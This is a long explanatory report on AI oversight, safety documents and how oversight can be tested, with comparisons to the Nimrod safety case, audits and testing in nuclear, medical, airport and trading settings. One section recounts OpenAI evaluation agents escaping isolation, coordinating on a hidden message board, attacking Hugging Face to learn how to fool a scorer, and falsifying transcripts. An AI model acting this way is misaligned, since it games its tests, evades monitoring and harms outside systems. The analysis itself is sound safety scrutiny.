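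The wider search is good evidence that Anthropic can find such incidents when it looks at the right transcripts. The first search missed the January incident because it didn't include the relevant ones, so a better detector wouldn't have helped. But seven months after an incident, it is too late to intervene, and a legal deadline that runs from discovery, like California's, starts only when the incident is found.

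*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the incidents Anthropic had found by the end of August as "a failure of operational security", along with two alignment problems. Anthropic had also announced wider access for independent evaluators, but too late for the misalignment review. METR got that access for a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In it, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

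### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to its technical report, the company ran the tests in an isolated environment and disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. The agents escaped the environment, broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face, and attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

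METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

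OpenAI had several chances to notice. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) gives the dates of the warnings, and METR gives the dates for the message board and the end of the runs.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used a message board and reached the internet without permission. | One internal team saw it. |
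| 27 June | An automated security flag went off. | Another team found activity linked to the task and a message board. |
| 5 July | The message board had an outage. | Staff opened a security incident. |
| 8 July | Agents set up the main board used in the attack. | – |
| 11 July | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. | – |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs ended. | – |
| About 18 July | – | OpenAI worked out what had happened. |

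OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sign and the attack, whereas the accounts clerk with instant payments had only a few seconds. Its staff and software detected something three times, so the failure was in understanding what the signs meant together and acting on them. Different teams saw different signs, and each sign may have looked like a minor oddity by itself. Closing the May message board wouldn't necessarily have prevented the July one, but it might have led OpenAI to check whether its agents were isolated before it launched tens of thousands more.

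It isn't clear that anybody stopped the attack. Activity fell as the runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. The runs came from two batches with different start times, so a simple time limit doesn't obviously explain it. Someone at OpenAI may have ended them for an unrelated reason, but it seems unlikely that the company was deliberately responding to the attack if it needed about another week to understand it. OpenAI has since deactivated and quarantined the unreleased model that, according to Jackson and Ford, ran 95% of the agents.

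The incident doesn't contradict OpenAI's March disclosure, which described monitoring for standard internal deployments, because these agents were in an evaluation. OpenAI argues in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident, which suggests that those guardrails weren't protecting the test environment. A reader of the March disclosure could easily have concluded that OpenAI was monitoring all its agents, when the monitoring may not have covered the riskiest ones.

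OpenAI had a good reason to disable some safeguards, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But a laboratory can switch off the filters that block hacking while leaving on the monitoring that alerts staff to it.

Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Rein thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour, and points out that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence. Even so, Rein argues that laboratories should protect the systems that record and display agents' actions as carefully as any other critical security system.

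### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would secure its research environments and expand its monitoring of models' reasoning. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published eight days later alongside the technical report, the company also promised to centralise its incident response, which is probably the change most relevant to the missed warnings.

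Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company now monitored all training runs, not just deployed models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Chen said it had moved 5% to 10% of its computing resources away from training. He described the known break-outs as one cluster from May and June, involving the same few models and testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz that the company had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and new monitoring systems.

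But on the day of Chen's interview, OpenAI reported that agents had again reached the internet without permission, for the first time since it took preventive measures. The Australian government also said OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system. The people responsible for that system couldn't start responding until they knew about the breach.

### Can outsiders check the claims?

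METR's investigation is the best independent account of the Hugging Face incident, but three people had only six days on site to study about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first warning in May. OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes were also out of scope, so METR couldn't assess why staff had missed the signs or whether the new monitoring would work.

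Jackson and Ford object that the company whose models escaped decided who investigated and what the investigators saw. METR praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. It also admitted that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR said this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

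METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, argues in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people are rushing to verify laboratories' safety claims before there is much to verify. Cotra thinks the industry will probably need shared standards to durably reduce the risk of losing control of AI. To write them, people must first agree on how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works. But companies' claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control.

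Cotra therefore wants laboratories and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outsiders can do little to check a claim like "our monitoring makes catastrophe unlikely". If a company reported that its monitor had caught 46 of 60 staged attacks, and described the 14 it missed, other researchers could argue about whether the attacks were realistic and whether the misses had something in common.

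Cotra expects three benefits from this openness. Companies could copy methods that work, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI development could help decide what is safe enough. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which matters because an evaluator's view can depend heavily on what a company provides. Ryan Greenblatt, another investigator, said their understanding of the Hugging Face incident "shifted greatly" on their final visit, when they got much more complete data.

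The laboratories' main stated reason for withholding evidence is commercial confidentiality. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". There is also a safety argument for withholding such information, because a competitor that learned how to speed up its research might be less careful.

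That reason is much stronger for research methods than for monitoring. Knowing that Anthropic's monitor missed 14 out of 60 attacks would hardly help a rival train a better model. Publishing how the attacks worked might help someone evade the monitor, but a company could wait until it had fixed the problem, or publish only the number of missed attacks.

METR has found a partial solution to the problem of redacted evidence. In the Anthropic assessment, it had the right to disclose whether redactions had affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still can't check the hidden evidence, but they know that it exists and that the conclusions depend on it.

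Cotra's argument is more convincing for claims about overall risk than for claims about particular safeguards. An assessor could test today whether OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, or whether its monitors cover every training run. METR staff have already tested parts of both companies' internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. METR nevertheless judged in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool Anthropic's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

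OpenAI now also argues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It regards full safety cases as something to work towards. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, who will work inside OpenAI to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These assessors could supply some of the evidence that Cotra wants, if OpenAI lets them publish what the monitors missed.

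## Why do organisations keep producing documents that pass review without helping operators?

Regulators, customers and courts often reward organisations for having safety documents, but seldom find out whether those documents help operators. Researchers who study organisations and accidents have described several ways this leads sensible people to write documents that operators on shift cannot use. Most of their evidence comes from industries other than AI, so how well their explanations apply to AI is partly a matter of judgement.

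### Looking like a proper organisation

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that modern societies have firm ideas about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Organisations that adopt these structures gain legitimacy, which brings money and support and makes them harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not the structures improve the work. Meyer and Rowan use this to explain why organisations in the same field look so alike on paper when their staff work in such different ways.

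However, general rules often fit particular work badly. Meyer and Rowan give the example of a bus company that must serve its required routes even when there are few passengers. An organisation would work worse if it enforced every such rule, but would lose support if it openly ignored them. Many organisations therefore keep the formal structure for outsiders to see and let their staff sort out the work informally, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Close inspection would expose the difference, so Meyer and Rowan predict that these organisations will minimise it. They think accreditors and boards of trustees will usually cooperate by taking credentials at face value.

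Suppose the hospital with the scan reader has a policy that radiologists supervise all AI tools. Measuring how many of the tool's errors they catch might force the hospital to record that the policy is failing, whereas the policy continues to look sound if nobody measures. Nearly half of the American hospitals in the 2024 national sample didn't evaluate their AI tools' accuracy after deployment. Decoupling would predict this, but many of those hospitals may have had nobody who could do the analysis.

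Meyer and Rowan illustrated their propositions with examples but didn't test them. They didn't think that organisations which decouple are lying. In their view, the good faith such ceremonies generate is "in no way fraudulent" and may even encourage staff to work hard at solving problems that the formal rules ignore.

### Auditing the checks

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they examine its system for checking its own work. This gives the organisation a reason to produce whatever records the auditors need. The auditors may end up confirming that the system exists without looking at the work it is meant to check.

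An auditor would understandably prefer records. In two days at the hospital, she could confirm that every radiologist had signed the training sheet for the scan reader. If she spent those two days in the reading room, she might see nothing go wrong, because the tool misses about ten bleeds in a normal month, fewer than one every two days.

Witnesses at the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash complained about this problem. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) quotes a former railway inspector who said that audits "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice, and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

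Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, collected investigators' statements from 44 major accident reports about what audits could have done but didn't, and found nine kinds of failure. Some auditors had misjudged how serious a threat was or hadn't dealt properly with a known problem that was getting worse. Others had concentrated on paperwork and neglected operations. Some audits "failed silently", meaning that the auditors missed a threat while praising the organisation's performance. An operator might be better off with no audit than with one of these, because managers who have just been praised are less likely to look for problems.

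We can't tell from these reports how often audits fail. Investigators already know what went wrong when they judge an earlier audit, and an audit that prevented an accident wouldn't appear in an accident report. In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson also studied what auditors ask organisations to fix. According to The Safety of Work, a podcast on which he discussed it, the study covered 327 corrective actions and found only a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety. He answered "Possibly, but it depends" when asked whether audits make work safer.

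### Documents that let work begin

Sometimes a safety document has to reassure the public. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for events such as enormous oil spills and nuclear war. Nobody had enough experience of such events to know whether the plans would work. He called these plans "fantasy documents". An organisation that wants to ship oil has to persuade people that it could clean up a spill, and a detailed plan can persuade them even if the clean-up is impossible. The experts who write such plans may believe in them too.

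*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) defines "safety work" as activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing a risk assessment, and the "safety of work" as the prevention of injury. The safety of work is extremely difficult to measure, so organisations offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance, but that companies still need it, because a company that did none couldn't convince anyone it was doing enough and would have to stop operating.

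Provan, Rae and Dekker recognise four kinds of safety work, listed in *Smoke screen safety*, a blog post that criticises their scheme: affirming that safety matters, proving it to outsiders, following rules, and changing the physical workplace. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, their 2019 paper, found that safety professionals concentrate on the first three. Changing the workplace was harder for them to do within their organisations, and many couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve. This is troubling because a better alarm or an extra colleague may help an operator more than another form.

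A document can also make things worse. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, use the term "enabling device" for a document that allows work to start, for instance by satisfying a contract. Suppose a company won't let an AI agent pay invoices until somebody has written a risk assessment. A project manager writes that trained staff will monitor the agent, and it starts paying suppliers that afternoon. The assessment has not reduced the risk of fraud, but it has removed the only restriction that stopped the agent from making payments.

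Hutchinson and colleagues suggest four ways in which such a document can become separated from the risk:

- its contents become more speculative than functional;
- its authors' assumptions seem more real once they are on paper;
- writing it satisfies people's need to solve a problem without solving it;
- managers start to manage the document instead of the problem.

The last of these would happen at the invoice company if its managers tracked how many risk assessments were overdue but not how many forged notices the clerk caught. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how common any of this is.

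### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded within minutes, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had touched a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew couldn't reach. They couldn't have put the fire out, so somebody had to find the hazard beforehand.

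The RAF had recently paid for a safety case that should have done this. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated the loss for the government and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

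Haddon-Cave found that 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case were still marked "open" and 30% "unclassified", according to the extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The hazard that destroyed XV230 was among them. He concluded that, at the handover in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer and QinetiQ a misleading impression of how much it had finished. In his 2017 speech, he adds that the customer signed off the safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. None of the people who flew or maintained Nimrods at their home base had helped to write it, and very few knew it existed.

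A signature on such a report can mean very little. In a procedure for military projects, the UK government defines "agree" as accepting that a document fairly represents the situation, as far as the signatory knows, and "endorse" as asserting that it meets the relevant policy, procedures and good practice. A signatory could therefore honestly agree a report while knowing little about fuel pipes, or endorse it without ever having seen the aircraft.

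The theories partly explain what went wrong with the Nimrod safety case. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, so the safety case became a tick-box exercise. If everyone already believed the aircraft was safe, the document's only remaining purpose was to meet the requirement to have one. Haddon-Cave also found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process of writing them rather than their substance, much as Power would have expected.

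*The Nimrod Review* also blamed simpler causes, including incompetence and money. It reported that managers were under orders to cut output costs by 20% in five years, and that a review team had warned in 1998 about low staffing and declining experience. It matters which explanation is right. More skilled authors with more time would have fixed an incompetent safety case, but if nobody wanted to hear about hazards, they might only have produced a more convincing one.

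Nimrod also differs from the hospital with the new scanner, where the vendor's file might have been accurate. The Nimrod safety case listed hazards that were still open, so anyone who counted them could have seen that the work was unfinished. Nimrod is therefore strong evidence that reviewers can approve a bad document, but weaker evidence that a good one would have been useless. Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

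He recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind authors that their job is to manage risk rather than assume safety. Each type of aircraft would have a single case, backed by a single register of risks and kept up to date throughout its life. The services or their regulator would write it, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted risk cases to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

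The new name would be the easiest of these to adopt without changing anything else. Involving operators is harder, but it might have helped with the Nimrod, because ground crews knew how a 30-year-old aircraft differed from its drawings. Even so, it might not have been enough, because the Nimrod had leaked fuel since the 1970s and Haddon-Cave thought people had come to accept the leaks as normal.

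### The same pressures on AI documents

A frontier developer's system card serves in some ways to let a release go ahead. California law requires the report on release day but sets no similar deadline for showing that staff can act on the monitor's alerts. OpenAI's proposal that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing a training run would give reviewers a useful chance to say no. It would also put the writers under pressure to finish while expensive computers sat idle. It is uncertain how much deadlines harm these documents, because the audits of model cards and system cards examined the finished text, not how long the writers had to produce it.

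There is better evidence that operators rarely write these documents. The templates that Arnold and colleagues reviewed are mainly for developers, and nobody who oversees a system daily helped revise Lucaj and colleagues' versions. The Nimrod safety case had the same gap. People who write for other developers naturally describe what developers want to know, such as the training data, and may never learn that the radiologist needed a list of scanners.

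Fear of blame affects what organisations write. In HindSight (2017), an aviation safety magazine, the intensive care doctor Carl Horsley counted 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in his organisation. Of these, 28% were out of date and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, even counting views by the people who wrote them. He explained that organisations often write such documents to satisfy outside agencies, and can say after an incident, "yes, we had a policy for that". Risk & Regulation's *Artefacts of risk management* similarly warns that risk registers may distract staff from managing risks if the registers also have to serve as evidence of who was accountable.

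AI developers have the same incentive. It could explain why disclaimers are so common in popular model cards, though some authors may have given honest advice about an experimental model. It also gives a Californian developer's lawyers a reason to prefer "appropriate monitoring" to a promise with a deadline. With that wording, the employee on duty doesn't know how quickly to respond.

Many reviewers of AI documents also see only the text, as METR's reviewers did when they judged Anthropic's monitoring from its risk report. Manheim and Homewood add that the AI Act gives no evidence for its claim that human oversight can be effective, and leaves standards bodies to define what such oversight requires. They share another researcher's fear that a human in the loop could become an "empty procedural shell". If the standards mostly require descriptions, a reviewer will have little way to tell whether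 a provider has an excellent override or has only described one well.

### What documentation is good for

This doesn't mean that operators would be safer without documentation. Haddon-Cave, who had good reason to distrust safety cases, called them "invaluable" when people use them properly.

Writing can force people to think. Gaube and colleagues' template exposed a flaw in a hiring arrangement before it caused any trouble. Senior railway executives told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that they had been surprised by the value of employees' contributions to safety cases. They probably wouldn't have asked for those contributions if they hadn't had to write the safety cases. The benefit depends on who does the writing, so a company loses most of it by having a consultant or a language model produce its documents.

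Records also preserve what people learn. The last crew of the Lion Air 737 MAX had to work out a response themselves because the previous captain's report left out the action that had worked. A hospital faces a slower version of this problem when a radiologist who knows how the scan reader tends to behave retires, because her successor can learn only from what she wrote down.

Outsiders can find gaps only in what they can read. Khuu and colleagues could criticise the support for OpenAI's claims about GPT-5 only because the company had published its system card. Investigators knew how much of the Nimrod analysis was unfinished because its authors had marked the hazards as open. Boeing left its reasoning about MCAS in an email, so outsiders did not scrutinise it until after the crashes. A company that documents its weaknesses honestly will look worse to a careless reader than one that documents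 nothing, so reviewers have reason to reward candour.

Enforcement also depends on documents. A regulator can't punish a company for breaking a commitment it never made, and a provider that has signed an EU declaration of conformity can't easily blame somebody else. An employee who reports a violation can cite even a vague framework. These benefits mostly reach operators indirectly and late, but a company that expects an investigation may take more care beforehand.

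Critics and defenders of safety documents disagree less than they seem to. Hutchinson and colleagues want practitioners to examine the symbolic side of the documents more critically, but don't propose abolishing the documents. The two sides mainly disagree about whether better documents will gradually lead to better oversight, or whether organisations will put the extra effort into satisfying reviewers.

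### Symbolic or merely immature?

AI documentation is new, and the EU's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Many of the gaps in today's documents could be ordinary faults of a new practice that people will correct as they gain experience. Inexperience doesn't excuse the faults in the Nimrod safety case, since the aircraft had been flying for decades and other industries already had plenty of experience with safety cases.

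Readers can rarely tell from a single document whether its authors were inexperienced or only wanted approval, because either might write "trained staff monitor the agent". Their response when somebody points out the problem is more informative. An author who only wanted approval would add a paragraph to the document, while an inexperienced one would ask the accounts clerk what she needs and change both the form and the payment software.

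By that standard, the evidence on AI developers is mixed. They raised their transparency scores after seeing their first results, which shows that they respond to reviewers but not that any operator benefited. OpenAI's promises after the Hugging Face break-in would change the work itself if the company keeps them, but it took a public incident to prompt them.

It would also help to know whether a document has ever stopped anything. If a company has approved 200 risk assessments and never delayed a launch, its engineers may be excellent and fix every problem before the assessment, or its assessments may be a formality. The drafts would help to show which, because if engineers were fixing the problems, the drafts should contain hazards that they later removed. Records of who opens a document would also help, and Horsley's count shows that an organisation can collect them easily. A document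 opened only by the people who wrote or audited it isn't helping anybody on shift, although a rarely opened emergency procedure might still be essential.

Meyer and Rowan's theory makes a riskier prediction, that organisations that rely on ceremony will avoid inspection. A company whose oversight is merely immature has much less reason to refuse an outsider who asks to watch its operators at work, since it would learn what to improve. It might still refuse for confidentiality reasons, so a refusal proves little by itself. Stronger evidence would be a company that welcomed reviews of its documents year after year but turned down every offer to test its oversight.

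The federal requirement for "source attributes" in American health care is about to end, which will partly test whether they help hospitals. Vendors will be free to stop updating them. If vendors stop and hospital safety teams don't notice, the attributes were probably serving the certification programme more than the hospitals. But if the teams write the same questions into their contracts and use the answers to check the tools on their own patients, the documents were doing some good, even if nurses never read them.

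## How can oversight be tested in practice?

An organisation can test its oversight with a checklist or an experiment. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum compare the two. A checklist turns the requirements of Article 14 into items for an auditor to tick, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and override the decisions that should be overridden.

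Checklists are cheap, and auditors already know how to use them, but an organisation can pass one even if its oversight doesn't work. The hospital could tick the box for training because the radiologist attended a session on automation bias, even if she can't pick out a misread scan. An experiment would show whether she can. But experiments need people who know how to run them, they take staff away from other work, and a result from one hospital may not hold at another. Langer, Lazar and Baum also think that a single study will often be inconclusive, so regulators may have to rely on analyses that pool many studies.

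They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but the hospital's checklist might give a clear but wrong result. The potential harm from a missed failure seems a better guide to when an experiment is worth the cost.

Some requirements, such as fairness, are hard to test by either method because people disagree about the right answer. Organisations can also defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible, so there is good reason to write down what would count as failure before the test begins.

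### What official texts ask for

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is a checklist that includes experiments. The EDPS wrote it so that EU institutions could assess themselves, and says it isn't a formal compliance tool. Among other things, an institution should:

- regularly inject anomalies into the operators' work, and record how accurately and quickly they respond;
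- measure the operators' average reaction time;
- track how many errors they detect and how often they override the system;
- set a maximum workload for each shift;
- let operators pause the whole system without fear of reprisal;
- periodically test how they decide without the system's help.

These measures are much more informative together than separately. A low override rate could mean that the system makes few errors or that staff have stopped looking for them. If the institution has planted 20 known errors in the work, it knows that staff should have made at least 20 overrides. An average reaction time can hide the responses that came too late, so an institution should also record the slowest ones.

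The EDPS sets no pass mark for any of these measures. It says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, the institution should fix it before putting it into use. Frequent interventions may therefore be a sign of a bad system, even if the overseer catches every error.

European standards bodies are also drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, to support the AI Act. The German standards institute, DIN, has published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Its contents list has headings for the reaction timeframe, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and testing for automation bias. Other headings cover the functions an overseer needs to disregard, override or reverse an output and to bring the system to a safe state.

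These are the right subjects, but only the headings are public, so people who haven't bought the draft can't tell whether a provider would have to reach a particular detection rate. The part on testing for automation bias takes up less than a page. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October, so the wording may still change. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

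Spain's AI supervisory agency makes a more concrete proposal in a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025). The agency recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice. In one of the guide's examples, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to recognise the mistake, mark it as wrong and enter the right dose.

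The proposal divides the work sensibly, because the vendor knows how to make its system fail and the deployer has the staff who must notice the failures. But a vendor has some reason to include easy errors, since customers who catch all of them will think well of the product, so the deployer should add errors of its own.

### How other industries do it

Nuclear regulators have perhaps the most thorough method. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out the criteria that staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use to review how well a plant's design suits the people who run it. In the last major test, crews in a simulator deal with accidents and other events using the plant's actual procedures and controls. The NRC wants the simulator to match the real control room closely, including the noise, the lighting and the delay before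 data reach the screen.

The rules on who takes part are strict. The crews should be people like those who will run the plant, such as licensed operators, rather than engineers or trainers. The company shouldn't pick crews known to perform well, reuse people from earlier evaluations or train anyone on the chosen scenarios. It also has to test the smallest crew that might be on shift. The people running the test may work for the same company but can't have helped design the system.

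For each scenario, the company must state in advance which measures decide whether the design passes and what result is good enough. It can base that standard on engineering requirements, an existing system that everyone accepts, several earlier systems or expert judgement. Other measures, such as the crew's workload, help explain a failure. The company must resolve every failure on a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted. It should also leave a margin of error, because crews' performance may vary more in a real plant than in a test.

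The NRC also wants companies to test what their risk analyses assume about operators. Under its criteria, reviewers would have had good reason to ask Boeing for a more realistic simulator test, with all the alerts that accompany a faulty sensor.

For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on a smaller test. Its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) updates guidance from 2016. According to Research Collective, a firm that specialises in this kind of testing, the revision changed the definitions and the advice on documentation but not the basic approach. A companion guidance that the FDA (2026) announced in May covers what manufacturers should submit.

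The FDA's 2016 text recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients. They should get the same training as real users, followed by a delay before the test, because people forget. The manufacturer must define success for each task beforehand and watch what participants do. Asking them afterwards is useful but not sufficient, since a user can make several errors without noticing any.

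There is no numerical pass mark. The manufacturer works out whether the design caused each error and changes the design if that would reduce a serious risk. Serious errors may remain only if the manufacturer shows that it can't practically reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk.

One of the FDA's rules would be especially useful for AI. If test participants make errors on critical tasks, the manufacturer can't just rewrite the instructions or promise more training. It has to provide new test data showing that the change worked. Under such a rule, if users missed bleeds on scans from an unfamiliar scanner and the vendor added a warning to the manual, it would have to test whether the warning worked.

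Airports test their staff during ordinary work. Software inserts a picture of a threat, such as a weapon, into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she responded correctly. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) calls for both a minimum and a maximum share of bags with false threats. Airports should also enlarge and refresh the library of pictures so that screeners don't learn to recognise them. The contents of the later EU rules, as reproduced by the Government of Gibraltar, still include this method, and Britain's Department for Transport has approved a library of fictional threats for screening equipment.

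The performance requirements are in a secret annex, because publishing them could help someone get a weapon past the screeners. The secrecy makes sense, but the public can't tell how good the result has to be. An AI company might give the same reason for hiding its monitors' detection rates. That reason would be more convincing if a regulator had seen the figures, as regulators have at airports.

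In algorithmic trading, the test covers the emergency stop, or kill function. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue where it trades. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's financial markets regulator, describes this ability as essential for managing risk. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the rest. Its compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to the kill function.

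Every year, the firm must test whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand heavy use. The test includes loads of twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, and it runs in an environment where it can't affect real trading. The firm must correct any deficiencies it finds.

Twice the recent peak is a clear standard, but it could still be too low. In the hypothetical version of Waymo's power cut, requests rose from 20 a minute to 100, and the agents could answer only 70. If the previous peak had been 20, a test at twice that level would have produced only 40 requests a minute, and the agents would have passed. Where one event can make every car request help at once, the company has to base the test on that event, not on past demand.

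### A test for one deployment

An organisation can combine these methods to test its own oversight. Suppose the company whose AI agent pays supplier invoices wants to know whether its accounts clerk can stop payments to fraudsters. It starts with this hazard because a payment to a forged account could be large and hard to recover, and the clerk is the main protection against it.

Before the test, the company writes down what would count as success. The clerk's arrangement must stop at least 90% of fraudulent payments before 16:00, when the bank sends them. The clerk may also delay no more than 5% of payments to suppliers who really have changed their bank details. Without the second limit, the clerk could pass by holding every payment.

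Someone who didn't design the process then writes the forged notices, based on real forgeries that the company or its bank has seen. The new bank account in each notice belongs to the company, so a missed forgery won't lose any money, though the company will have to pay the supplier again the next day.

The tester should send the forged change-of-account notices to the same inbox as real ones. If the tester put them directly on the clerk's list, the test would miss forgeries that the agent never marked as a change of account. A test that starts from the cause of a failure also produces the other signs that would accompany that failure.

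The test should include everyone who does the job, including whoever covers for the clerk's holidays, and the busy days at the end of the month. The company tells staff that it will send false notices but not when. It sends one a day for 60 working days, and 300 suppliers really do change their accounts in that time.

The results might look like this:

| What happened | Forged notices |
|---|---|
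| Company sent the notice | 60 |
| Agent put the account on the clerk's list | 57 |
| Clerk suspected that something was wrong | 54 |
| Clerk understood that it was fraud | 52 |
| Clerk held the payment before 16:00 | 48 |

The arrangement failed because it stopped only 80% of the payments in time. The test revealed several problems, each with a different remedy. The agent overlooked three changes, so the company needs to fix the software. The clerk noticed nothing wrong with three more, and better information on the screen might prevent that.

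In two cases, the clerk thought the supplier had mistyped the account number and replied to the email to ask for a correction. With a real forgery, that reply would have gone to the fraudster. Training on what to do with a suspicious notice should help. In the other four, the supplier didn't call back until the next day, which was too late. A rule that holds every payment to a new account until somebody has spoken to the supplier would solve that without requiring the clerk to be more observant.

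Such a rule would also delay more genuine payments. Suppose the clerk had already held up 24 of the 300 real changes past 16:00, or 8%. That is over the company's limit, so the company has to decide whether to relax the limit or give the clerk more time for phone calls.

This test covers only part of what oversight might achieve. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding aims: people can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it to do better than either would alone. To test the first, the company could switch off the agent one morning and see whether staff can pay the day's invoices by hand. To test the third, it would also need to know how many forgeries the clerk catches without the agent, and how many the agent would catch if nobody checked its work.

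The hospital would have to adapt the method, because it shouldn't hide fake scans among those of real patients at night. It could instead give radiologists a simulated shift with stored scans, including some with bleeds that the tool missed, and with the usual phone calls and interruptions. It should measure how long each scan with a missed bleed waits before a radiologist reads it, and compare that with how long such a patient can safely wait.

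An organization can test a tool's stop control with little effort by calling the vendor's support line at three in the morning. If nobody answers, that one call shows that staff can't rely on the vendor to switch off the tool at night, though showing that a safeguard works takes many more trials.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose an operator catches every seeded failure. Her true detection rate could still be below 100%, because she may have been lucky. If she catches *n* failures out of *n*, the lowest detection rate that the company can claim with 95% confidence is:

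minimum detection rate = 0.05^(1/*n*)

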